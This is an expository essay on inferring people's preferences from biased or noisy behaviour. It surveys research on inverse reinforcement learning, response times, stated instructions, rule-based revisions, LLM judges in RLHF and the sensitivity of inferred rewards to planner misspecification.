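AI researchers have tried to learn the planner with a neural network. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated demonstrators who moved around small grids with systematic biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards or being overconfident about where their moves would take them. They trained the network to predict a demonstrator's actions from a map and a reward.

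In one version, the researchers gave the network the true rewards for some of the grids and trained it to reproduce the demonstrator's behavior there. They then froze the network and looked for the rewards that best explained behavior in the other grids. In another version, they knew none of the rewards. They started with a network that planned almost optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Starting with a near-optimal planner is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this version needed one.

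The results were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that researchers should combine learning from data with what they already know about human biases. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, so these errors may now do much less harm. But improving the networks doesn't establish that a person plans the same way when the reward is unknown.

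Later work has mostly considered narrower kinds of planner. For example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered people who choose badly at first but improve. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) assumed the bias was known and showed that it can make rewards easier or harder to infer. *From Observation to Intervention* is about whether an observer can tell that a person is biased at all.

### Setting the payoffs to zero

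The study simulates users who repeatedly choose between slot machines that pay 1 or 0. Each user has a belief about how often each machine pays, and usually plays the one that seems best but sometimes tries others. An observer sees which machines they play but not what they win.

Suppose a user overlooks a quarter of her wins and mistakes 15 percent of her losses for wins. She then perceives a machine that pays 60 percent of the time as paying $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.4$, or 51 percent, of the time. She therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose machine pays 51 percent of the time. Classifiers given up to 800 choices per user did no better than guessing at telling the two users apart.

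This proof covers a fixed bias. With confirmation bias, the more strongly a user expects to win, the more likely she is to mistake a loss for a win. It is still unknown whether passive observation can reveal this bias, but an observer can reveal it by setting one machine's payoffs to zero. An unbiased user soon stops playing that machine, while a biased user who was confident in it sees wins that didn't happen and keeps playing. This resembles Smith's payments, because the observer knows that the machine is worth nothing while the intervention lasts.

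In simulations, an observer who could also force users to keep playing the machine needed about 16 rounds to identify biased users with 95 percent accuracy. An observer who had to wait for users to choose the machine needed about 27 rounds, but caused unbiased users about 10 forced losses on average instead of 16. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker, at 260 rounds.

The method fails for a user who overlooks some wins but never mistakes a loss for a win, because she sees a run of losses correctly, just as an unbiased user would. The researchers have not tried it on people. They think that 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes in practice. A person might also keep playing because she correctly suspects that the machine is only temporarily broken, and the observer would then mistake her good judgment for bias.

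### Does the planner carry over?

All these methods help with unknown rewards only if people use the same planner in the new situation as they did where the reward was known. Let $p$ be the planner measured where the reward is known, and $\pi_2$ the person's policy in the new situation. The analyst looks for a reward $R_2$ such that $p(R_2) = \pi_2$. If no such reward exists, the person is not using $p$ in the new situation. Finding one doesn't prove that the person is using $p$, because other planners can produce the same policy from other rewards.

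Suppose the woman in the betting example expects a run of heads or tails to end when she bets money, but to continue when she bets fruit. She likes apples more than oranges, so she chooses apples on heads after three heads and apples on tails after three tails. An analyst who assumed that she held the same beliefs in both kinds of bet would conclude that she prefers oranges, and could not detect the error from her fruit bets, because they fit both explanations.

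We could settle the matter by offering her an apple or an orange with no coin involved, if we assume that she makes no mistake in such a simple choice. Köszegi and Rabin say that a theory of mistakes will often need assumptions about when people don't make them.

The theory also has to identify the right mistake. They give the example of a pregnant woman who wants and expects to give birth without anesthetics but asks for them during labor. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. Or she may have lacked the self-control to carry out a plan she still endorsed, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide. An analyst who applied the wrong theory to her other choices would misread those too.

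There is some evidence against assuming that a person's planner stays the same from one setting to another. Chen and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how consistently customers chose in a supermarket and how consistently they chose in an experiment. In Anderson and colleagues' tennis data, the model of a server who plans for the whole game fits Djokovic's serves to Nadal slightly better than the other two models do, but it fits his serves to Murray much worse, even though the presumed reward is the same against both opponents.

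Paying people can change how they plan. The commuter might respond to the bonus by timing her walk for the first time, discover her mistake, and start leaving at 7:55. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that she had known the walking time all along and had preferred to stay at home.

For demonstrations, the assumption is most plausible when the mistake has little to do with the person's goal. Suppose researchers pay a driver to reach an address as quickly as possible, and his route shows that he underestimates traffic on the ring road. He probably underestimates it on his own trips too. It is less safe to assume that he plans as far ahead or is as attentive when nobody is paying him. The researchers could test their estimate of his planner on more paid trips, at the times and places he usually drives. They would still have to assume that he drives the same way when he chooses the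 destination.

For comparison labels, researchers can plant an error in an otherwise good answer so they know which answer is better. Suppose raters who notice the error pick the sound answer, and raters who miss it pick the flawed one, which is more fluent. If 40 percent of raters pick the sound answer, then 40 percent noticed the error.

Now suppose that in an ordinary pair, 75 percent of raters prefer the more fluent answer. If the fluent answer contained an error as noticeable as the planted ones, only 60 percent would prefer it, so the researchers might conclude that it is sound. But if raters notice only 25 percent of natural errors, 75 percent would prefer the fluent answer even if it contained one.

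The measured error rate is more likely to apply to other pairs if the planted errors resemble natural ones, raters can't tell which pairs are tests, and raters get the same time and pay for test pairs as for the rest. Researchers can meet these conditions fairly well for arithmetic slips or bugs in short programs, but not for errors they wouldn't recognize themselves or for questions of taste, which have no agreed right answer.

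## Collecting response times, beliefs and second thoughts

Researchers can't plant errors in questions of taste, but they can collect more than a rater's label. They can time her, track her eyes, ask what she wants and what she expects, and let her change her mind. They can also ask someone else whether she made a mistake. Each kind of evidence helps only with a further assumption about how it relates to her reward.

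### How long a choice takes

People usually take longer to choose between options they like about equally. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this regularity to infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming a particular shape for the noise.

In their model, a person comparing $x$ with $y$ perceives a difference in utility, $v$, that varies from one occasion to the next but averages $u(x) - u(y)$, the true difference. She picks $x$ when $v$ is positive and $y$ when it is negative. Under these assumptions, how often she picks each option reveals nothing about which she prefers, as Haile and colleagues' example of a player with unbiased errors showed.

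Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add the assumption that she decides faster when the perceived difference is larger, whichever option it favors. The relation between difference and speed can have almost any decreasing shape. Let $p$ be the probability that she picks $x$, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of her $x$ choices and her $y$ choices that take no longer than $t$. They prove that if

$$p\,F_x(t) \ge (1-p)\,F_y(t) \quad \text{for all } t > 0,$$

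then $u(x) \ge u(y)$. In other words, $x$ must be at least as common as $y$ among the choices she makes before any deadline, however early.

The choices she makes before a deadline are the ones in which the size of the perceived difference $v$ exceeded some $c$. The condition therefore means that, for every $c$, $v$ is above $c$ at least as often as it is below $-c$, so the average of $v$ can't be negative.

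In Haile and colleagues' example, the worse action usually looks slightly better but occasionally looks much worse, so the player's rare choices of the better action would be the fastest. The better action then leads at early deadlines and the worse one at late deadlines, so the condition holds in neither direction. The economist learns nothing from the test but doesn't reach the wrong conclusion.

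Lopsided noise can arise naturally when a person's appetite for risk varies. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues imagine such a person choosing between 1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. She takes the certain payment 60 percent of the time, but the gamble gives her slightly more utility on average, because when she prefers it she often prefers it by a lot. An economist who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that she prefers the certain payment.

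If the noise is symmetric, the condition always holds for one option or the other, so symmetry can be tested. The Bradley–Terry model fits any split of labels on a single pair of answers. But if a rater's fastest choices favor one answer and her choices overall favor the other, no symmetric noise can explain her labels and response times together.

Symmetric noise also lets us rank options that she has never compared. Suppose she picks $z$ over $x$ 80 percent of the time, and the true difference is $d$. By symmetry, $v$ is above $2d$ as often as it is below 0, which is 20 percent of the time. The choices with $v$ above $2d$ are her fastest choices of $z$, and they make up a quarter of all her choices of $z$. The larger $d$ is, the shorter the cutoff time that separates this quarter from the rest. If she picks $z$ over $y$ two-thirds of the time, we use the cutoff for her fastest half instead.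 If that cutoff is longer than the one for $x$, then $y$ is closer to $z$ than $x$ is, and she prefers $y$ to $x$. Comparing average response times could give the wrong answer.

None of this separates a taste from a systematic mistake, because the noise has to average zero. A rater who overlooks a flaw thinks the flawed answer is much better and picks it quickly. The commuter may leave at 8:00 without hesitation whether she likes being at home or misjudges the walk.

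### Timing and gaze when the right answer is known

In an appendix, Xing used an existing perception experiment to measure how much response times reveal. In 31,854 trials, 25 participants judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenter set the gap between the bars at one of four sizes, including zero.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the gap's direction and size together, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Identifying one of four sizes can take up to 2 bits, so one response time reveals little about the size, though researchers could combine many.

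Gaze also predicted choices. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, compared with 1.14 for one extra step in the size of the gap. Xing compares this to the defaults in the attention model. But people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it, and we can't tell from the data whether gaze influences the choice or the choice influences gaze.

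Xing hopes that response times will show whether raters split evenly because two answers are nearly tied or because one has a hidden flaw. The experiment doesn't test this, since the gap between the bars was always visible. A rater who can't find the flaw in an answer may deliberate as long as she would over a real tie.

The *drift-diffusion model*, psychologists' standard account of choices and response times, makes this limit clearer. In this model, noisy evidence drifts toward the preferred option at an average speed $v$ until it reaches a threshold $b$ on either side. If we ignore response times, this is the Bradley–Terry model with log odds of $2bv$. Response times help separate $b$ from $v$, because a cautious rater with a high threshold takes longer. But $v$ still depends on both how much better one answer is and how easily she can see the difference.

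### Raters who care more than others

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model to find the average preference of anonymous raters who disagree. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer answer $A$ by 1 point, the rest prefer $B$ by 3, and every rater has a decision threshold of 1. About 59 percent of the labels will favor $A$, even though the raters prefer $B$ by a third of a point on average. Collecting more labels would make the 59 percent more precise but wouldn't correct the error. However, the minority decides more than twice as fast, taking 0.33 units of time on average, compared with 0.76 for the majority.

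Their method counts each label as $+1$ or $-1$ and weights it according to response time, with quick choices counting most. They prove that only one smooth weighting function gives the correct average for every possible mix of raters. This function depends on the threshold, which they estimate from the fastest responses. The method works even if each rater provides only one label.

The test used 13,793 decisions in which 98 people chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The goal was to estimate how people on average trade off money against delay, using anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the method's estimate pointed within about 4 degrees of the average of the participants' individually estimated preferences, while the estimate from choices alone stayed about 6 or 7 degrees away. This is a real improvement, but there were only two features to weigh, and the choice-only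 estimate was already close.

The method assumes that all raters have the same threshold. If some are just hasty, it counts their speed as strong feeling and gives them too much influence. This could be a serious problem with AI outputs, because the time a rater spends on two long answers is mostly reading time. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to subtract a delay unrelated to the decision, but reading speed varies between people and texts. Averaging also assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing for different people, which no individual's choices can show.

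*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) gives a way to train reward models so that small errors in modeling response times don't bias the reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers systems that infer a new person's reward from a few examples. It proves that labels alone aren't enough in general, and that adding response times solves the problem if people follow the drift-diffusion model. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times.

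### Asking people what they want

Another approach is to ask people to describe their preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested how well this works. The 267 participants made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. Later they made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each participant's new choices from the first 13 choices alone, and another predicted them from the written instructions alone. Participants had a reason to write good instructions because an agent's decisions might determine their bonus.

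| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder problems. A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, did about as well as Claude, at 75 percent.

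Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. The instructions Claude wrote support this, since they show that text can convey nearly everything useful in the choices. But Claude's instructions were 1,546 characters long, against 239 for the participants' own, so some participants may have written too little.

Individual results varied widely. Past choices worked better for 46 percent of participants, instructions worked better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Past choices had the largest advantage for people who often violated standard expected-utility theory. Such a person might prefer a certain prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but also prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The theory rules out this combination because the second pair of options is the first with both probabilities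 divided by four. Participants who never made such reversals communicated about equally well through past choices and instructions.

The experiment scored each agent on how well it predicted further choices. If someone makes the same mistake in both rounds, an agent that copies the mistake scores a point, and an agent that follows her instruction to avoid it loses one. So the results show that past choices are slightly better for predicting what people will do, but not that they are a better guide to what people want.

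When a user's instructions conflicted with the evidence from her actions, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Someone who switched between the two models would change how much her words count relative to her actions, probably without knowing it.

### Asking people what they expect

A choice depends on what a person thinks will happen as well as on what she wants. Suppose a rater prefers a coding assistant that asks before changing a file to one that goes ahead. Going ahead saves her 1 if the change works and costs her $c$ if it breaks something. If she thinks it will break something with probability $q$, she prefers to be asked whenever

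$$q\,c > 1 - q.$$

If she puts the risk at 50 percent, her label shows only that $c$ is above 1, and she may just have a low opinion of the assistant. If she puts it at 5 percent, the same label shows that $c$ is above 19, so she must care a great deal about her files. Evidence that the assistant rarely breaks anything might change her mind in the first case but not in the second.

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should ask people for their expectations, as probabilities, instead of assuming them. The answers can show that a choice reveals less than it seemed to. If the commuter says the walk takes twelve minutes, she knows she will miss the train, so she must prefer the extra time at home. If she says nine, she thinks she can leave at 8:00 and still catch the train, so we can't infer from her choice which she values more.

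Ellis and Huang collected beliefs as well as choices. They asked participants to choose between the two AI agents, and later paid them 25 cents for each correct guess of how many choices an agent had predicted. Leaving out ties, 56 percent had chosen the agent that did better for them, which is not significantly different from chance. An observer who assumed that people knew how well the agents worked might infer that many of them enjoy giving instructions or dislike having their past choices analyzed. But 82 percent had chosen an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other. For most participants, a mistaken belief is therefore enough to explain a poor choice, without assuming a preference for one kind of agent.

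Participants gave their guesses later in the experiment, so this relies on their beliefs not having changed since they chose. Some may have adjusted their guesses to justify their choice. Asking for beliefs first would avoid that problem, but might make people think about accuracy when they otherwise would not have.

### Giving people a chance to reconsider

Researchers can show someone the problem with her choice and see what she does, rather than decide for her whether it was a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, most of them students at Ohio State University. They first presented six standard rules of rational choice, including transitivity. For each rule, participants could let it make a decision for them or make the decision themselves. About 85 percent accepted each rule.

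Nielsen and Rehbeck then had the participants choose between lotteries for which people's choices often break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not. When someone's choices conflicted with a rule she had accepted, she saw the two side by side and could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. A random draw decided which of the original and revised decisions would count for payment.

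To check whether people just go along with any rule, the experiment also included the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, was that someone who chooses $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$ should choose $C$ over $A$. Only about 11 percent accepted these opposite rules. The table shows what people did when their choices conflicted with rules they had accepted. It includes a later online experiment with 500 people, which focused on *independence*, the rule that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same way shouldn't change which of the two you prefer.

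| Accepted rule | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Its opposite | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

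Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a change of lotteries as correcting a mistake. This is plausible for transitivity, since people resolved two-thirds of the conflicts by following the rule and none by following its opposite, though the numbers are small. It is much less plausible for independence, because people in the online experiment were exactly as willing to change their lotteries to fit the opposite rule as to fit independence. This suggests that many revisions came from confusion or a general willingness to follow rules.

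A revision can also create a preference. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched them all to what the rule would pick. If this person had no clear preference between the lotteries before, they got one by following the rule. Online participants who changed their lotteries to fit independence first clicked after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule, but a quick decision could mean either that they felt strongly about the rule or that they gave it little thought. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their lotteries than to drop the rule, while those who scored above average did both about equally often.

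The design also didn't let participants revise choices that already fitted the rules, so we don't know how many they would have changed simply because they got a second look. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, study a related difficulty: people who revise an earlier plan may have received new information in the meantime.

A stronger test would be to bring participants back a week later and give them new lotteries without mentioning the rules. If they broke the rules again, their revisions probably reflected the situation more than any lasting preference. If they kept to the rules, they might have discovered what they wanted all along or picked up a new habit. To treat the revised choice as the better guide to people's values, researchers have to assume that people choose better when they know more about what their choices imply. This assumption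 is normative, though it seems reasonable and Nielsen and Rehbeck state it openly.

The same approach could work for comparison labels. Raters could first say whether accuracy should always outweigh style, then review any labels where they picked a stylish answer with a factual error. Some raters should also see the opposite rule, so researchers can tell how many revisions are due to the rule itself.

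### Letting an AI model judge the mistakes

Researchers can also let an outside judge decide which labels are mistakes. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on human judgments such as comparison labels. One of the paper's examples is a famous puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student and campaigner against discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller.

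For each label, the judge estimates the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflects a bias. The method then multiplies the difference in reward for that label by

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which the multiplier falls to one half and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. A multiplier near zero means that the label hardly affects the learned reward.

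Horter and colleagues tested this on questions that psychologists and other researchers had designed to provoke biases. They used no human raters, but simulated labels in which the biased answer won three times out of four. On the larger of their two datasets, an AI model trained on these labels in the usual way gave the right answer less than 2 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent before training. With the judge's multipliers, the trained model was right 68 percent of the time. The improvement depended heavily on the judge, exceeding 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that it recognized most reliably but reaching at most 1 point for the 4 types on which it did little better than chance.

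The method resembles Xing's model without defaults, except that its multiplier depends on which answer the rater picked. This lets the multiplier reverse a majority, which attention can never do in Xing's model. Suppose three labels favor the biased answer and get a multiplier of 0.1, while one favors the right answer and gets 0.9. The best-fitting reward then puts the right answer ahead by about 1.7, so the judge in effect overrides the majority of raters. At that difference, the formula gives the two possible labels probabilities of 82 and 46 percent, which add up to more than 100, so the multipliers can't describe how any rater chooses.

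The judge depends on human decisions about what counts as a bias. The designers of the datasets decided which answers are right, and Horter and colleagues used those answers to choose $k$ and $\theta$. For the larger dataset, they also used 20 examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge tended to be wrong, and reversed its verdicts there. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly said risks paternalism, but argue that they do so only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally.

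That defense is strongest for questions of logic and probability, though even there a rater might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which could make the popular answer about Linda correct. The defense is weaker for preferences. Psychologists have shown that people often mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it, but this may be a mistake or simply how losing feels to them. Researchers could return a suspicious label to the rater with the judge's explanation and ask whether she wants to change it, instead of giving the label less weight.

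## How much a wrong model of the human matters

Response times, stated beliefs and second thoughts can improve a model of how someone decides, but the model will never be exactly right. The results on anchors and multiple environments assume the analyst knows the planner, while Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes the analyst knows nothing about it. Most analysts are in between, with a roughly correct model of the planner and some idea of how it might be wrong.

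They can state the planner they assume and list plausible departures from it. They can then find every reward that fits the observed choices under any of these planners and check which decisions are the same under all of those rewards. For example, the rater who prefers a coding assistant that asks before changing a file reveals a lower limit on $c$, the harm to her from a change that breaks something relative to the benefit of one that works. The limit depends on how likely she thinks a break is. If her estimate could be anywhere between 5 and 20 percent, the limit is lowest at 20 percent, where her choice implies only that $c$ is above 4. The identified set therefore contains every $c$ above 4. If a change really has a 25 percent chance of breaking something, the assistant should ask whenever $c$ is above 3, so asking is right for every reward in the set. If the chance is 10 percent, it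 should ask only when $c$ is above 9, so the right decision differs across the set.

### Errors that a noisy planner tolerates

Whether an error in the planner matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. Suppose a person with reward $R$ follows the planner $p$, but the analyst assumes $\hat p$. With unlimited data, the analyst finds some reward $\hat R$ that satisfies

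$$\hat p(\hat R) = p(R).$$

The assumed planner is *robust* to this error for a given use if every such $\hat R$ serves that use as well as $R$ would. Skalse and Abate consider two uses. Someone who wants the best policy for the environment where the data came from needs $\hat R$ to have the same optimal policies as $R$. Someone who may have to settle for a suboptimal policy needs $\hat R$ to rank all policies in the same order as $R$.

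They also require that $\hat p$ can produce every policy that $p$ can, so the analyst couldn't discover the errors they study by checking whether any reward fits.

They examine the perfect planner and two noisy ones. The maximum-entropy planner is the standard noisy planner from the two-state example, and it allows for noise in later choices when it values an action. The *Boltzmann* planner turns values into probabilities in the same way, but it values each action as if all later choices will be perfect.

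| Assumed planner | The best policy is still right if the person… | The whole ranking is still right if the person… |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | matches the assumption exactly and sometimes takes each optimal action | (no guarantee, even with the right planner) |
| Boltzmann | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | is a Boltzmann planner with any amount of noise |
| Maximum entropy | (no simple condition) | is a maximum-entropy planner with any amount of noise |

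Assuming a perfect planner leaves no room for mistakes, because it means treating whatever the person does as optimal. Assuming a Boltzmann planner leaves much more room if we only need the best policy. Suppose someone takes the fastest of three routes 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. One of the slower routes adds five minutes and the other adds two hours. An analyst who assumes a Boltzmann planner will correctly infer which route is best, but will also infer that she likes the other two equally, because she takes them equally often. If the best route is closed, an assistant using this reward has no reason to avoid the two-hour delay.

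This tolerance doesn't extend to the commuter who misjudges her walk, because she takes the worse action almost every time. Nor does it cover confusing the two noisy planners. Suppose a diner chooses, with no discounting, between a café with one dish worth 1 to her and a café with ten dishes worth 0 each. If she is a Boltzmann planner, she favors the first café, with log odds of 1. If she is a maximum-entropy planner, she values the second at $\log 10$, or 2.3, because it offers more options, and chooses it 79 percent of the time. An analyst who sees those choices and assumes a Boltzmann planner will infer that the second café is better by 1.3, and will send her there even though the first is better for her.

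### Small errors about patience

Skalse and Abate's second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that the inferred reward can be far from the true one even when the discount factor is almost correct. Their first paper had presumed otherwise. The second paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are usually about 0.5 apart. For any planner with a constant discount factor, and in any environment where actions make a difference, any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one.

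For example, suppose a woman can pay a cost that she values at 89.5 to receive 100 one period later. Her discount factor is 0.90, so investing is worth $-89.5 + 0.90 \times 100 = 0.5$ to her, and she invests 62 percent of the time. An analyst who knows about the 100 but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will infer a cost of 90.5, because $-90.5 + 91$ is also 0.5. That estimate is only about 1 percent too high, but an assistant that combines it with her correct discount factor will calculate that investing is worth $-0.5$ and advise against it.

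If the assistant also uses 0.91, the two errors cancel and it gives the right advice. The errors stop canceling when the environment changes. For example, if the return rises to 110 but takes two periods to arrive, investing is worth $-0.4$ to her, while the assistant calculates $+0.6$.

She loses little in either case because she barely cares whether she invests. The theorem makes such errors look worse because its distance measures the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is only 0.5 here. However, the error in the inferred cost is always 1 percent of the return, so it can reverse the advice whenever large costs and benefits nearly cancel. The same paper proves that small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging, for a similar reason. For example, if someone chooses an option 50.1 percent of the time, a tiny error can reverse her apparent preference.

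A constant discount factor may also be the wrong kind of model. Experiments suggest that people discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ for some number $k$. Such people can change their minds just because time has passed, which never happens with a constant factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of $-1$, exercising $-16$, and enjoying the results 30, each one step apart. Going home is worth 0, and $k$ is 1. A woman who hasn't yet joined values the whole plan at $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she would rather go home.

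What she does depends on her planner. With a *resolute* planner, she sticks to the original plan and exercises. With a *naive* one, she buys the membership and then goes home. With a *sophisticated* one, she foresees that she would go home, so she never joins.

Skalse and Abate show that even knowing the planner and the discounting exactly may not be enough to work out from a human's behavior which policy is optimal. In almost any environment that eventually ends, two rewards can produce the same human behavior but have different optimal policies under a constant discount factor, provided that this factor weights the next step differently than the human's discounting does.

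Suppose the woman at the gym is a naive planner with the usual noise. She buys the membership 73 percent of the time and, once there, exercises 27 percent of the time. The same percentages would follow from a different reward, in which buying the membership is worth 1, exercising is worth $-1$, and exercise brings no later benefit. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, exercising is worthwhile under the original reward, for a total of 8.9, but under the second reward it is best to join and go home. She may be failing to do what she wants, or she may like having a membership and dislike exercise.

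An analyst who assumed a Boltzmann planner with a constant discount factor would miss the first possibility, because in that model someone who expects to go home gains nothing from joining unless she likes the membership itself. Even if the analyst knew that the original reward was right, an assistant would still need to know whether to serve the woman's wishes when she joined or her later wish to go home. Better data on her discounting wouldn't answer that question, because it is normative.

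These theorems show what can go wrong, not how often it does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors. So improving the planner is still worthwhile, even though no level of accuracy guarantees a good reward.

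### Predictions that every fitting reward shares

Economists often need a forecast more than the reward itself. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) identifies which forecasts are the same for every reward that fits the observed choices. It assumes that the planner, the discount factor and people's beliefs are known.

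In the two-state example, the true reward was 1 for being in B, and an altered reward fitted equally well by giving 9 for pressing "go" in A and $-9$ for pressing it in B. Suppose we pay the person an extra 0.9 each time she presses "go" in A. Both rewards predict that she will press it 78 percent of the time, up from 71 percent. The payment adds the same amount to both rewards, so they still differ only in ways that don't affect her behavior. In general, the forecast is identified if a policy adds a fixed, known amount to the reward for an action or removes an option.

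A percentage change is different because its effect depends on the size of the reward, which her choices don't reveal. If we raise the reward for pressing "go" in A by 10 percent, the true reward stays at 0 and predicts no change, while the altered reward rises from 9 to 9.9 and again predicts 78 percent. A government can therefore forecast firms' response more safely when it pays them a fixed sum to enter a market than when it pays a fixed share of their entry costs. Choices also usually don't identify the effect of changing what actions lead to, as when the buttons are swapped.

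Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested this on American farmland, where owners choose each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had assumed that some of the costs of switching between uses were zero. Kalouptsidi's team instead estimated those costs from land resale prices and rejected the assumption. The old and new models still predicted the same long-run response to a lasting rise in crop returns, which is an identified forecast. But they predicted opposite responses to a higher cost of replanting crops, a change that resembles a fertilizer tax.

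Working out whether people will be better off requires stronger conditions than identifying a forecast of their behavior, so the forecast alone may not be enough. This limits how much the approach can help an AI system that has to decide what is good for someone.

When a forecast isn't identified, economists can still calculate its range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, search the identified set for the rewards that give the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest. For the 10 percent increase, if we know that staying in A is worth 0 and pressing "go" there is worth between 0 and 9, the forecast is between 71 and 78 percent. That range may be narrow enough to make a decision.

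Kalouptsidi and colleagues applied the method to subsidies for exporters. An earlier study had found that subsidizing export revenue gives the highest net return and subsidizing the cost of starting to export gives the lowest. That study relied on several strong assumptions, including that firms recover nothing when they stop exporting. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that the ranking holds under weaker assumptions, as long as the amount firms recover is the same in all circumstances. If the amount can vary, subsidizing the cost of starting might be best, so a government considering these subsidies would know to investigate whether it does.

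### Bounds when the goal is known

Similar bounds apply to AI systems with known goals but unknown beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask whether an observer can predict an AI's choices when its environment changes. They assume that the AI always chooses what it believes is best and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its original environment.

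In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments. Among its original patients, 40 percent have good blood pressure. For these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 2 works half the time. The AI must now treat people who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure.

The data don't show how the other 60 percent of patients would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good, and the AI could believe anything about that. It might expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of the new patients, and treatment 2 for 20 to 80 percent. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't rule out either choice. If 80 percent of the original patients had good blood pressure, the ranges would be 80 to 100 percent and 40 to 60 percent, and the observer could be sure the AI would choose treatment 1. Predictions are therefore more reliable when the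 new situation was already common in the data.

The economists derive their bounds by treating people's beliefs as known and the reward as unknown, while Bellot and colleagues do the reverse. We are usually uncertain about both a person's beliefs and her reward, and about whether she chooses what she believes is best. Allowing for all three uncertainties can only widen the bounds.

### When an AI optimizes the inferred reward

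A roughly right planner can still be very useful. The Google Maps model is the largest real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, and it improved route quality as its researchers measured it. The inferred reward reflects how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

Conditions were favorable because people had already traveled much the same roads and drivers can ignore a bad suggestion. But a better route-quality score doesn't show that the model accurately represents what drivers value. If quality means agreement with the routes people took, a model scores well by copying their mistakes. If it means faster trips, whoever chose that measure has assumed that drivers want speed. To learn more about drivers' values, researchers could tell them about alternatives they overlooked and see whether the drivers change their routes.

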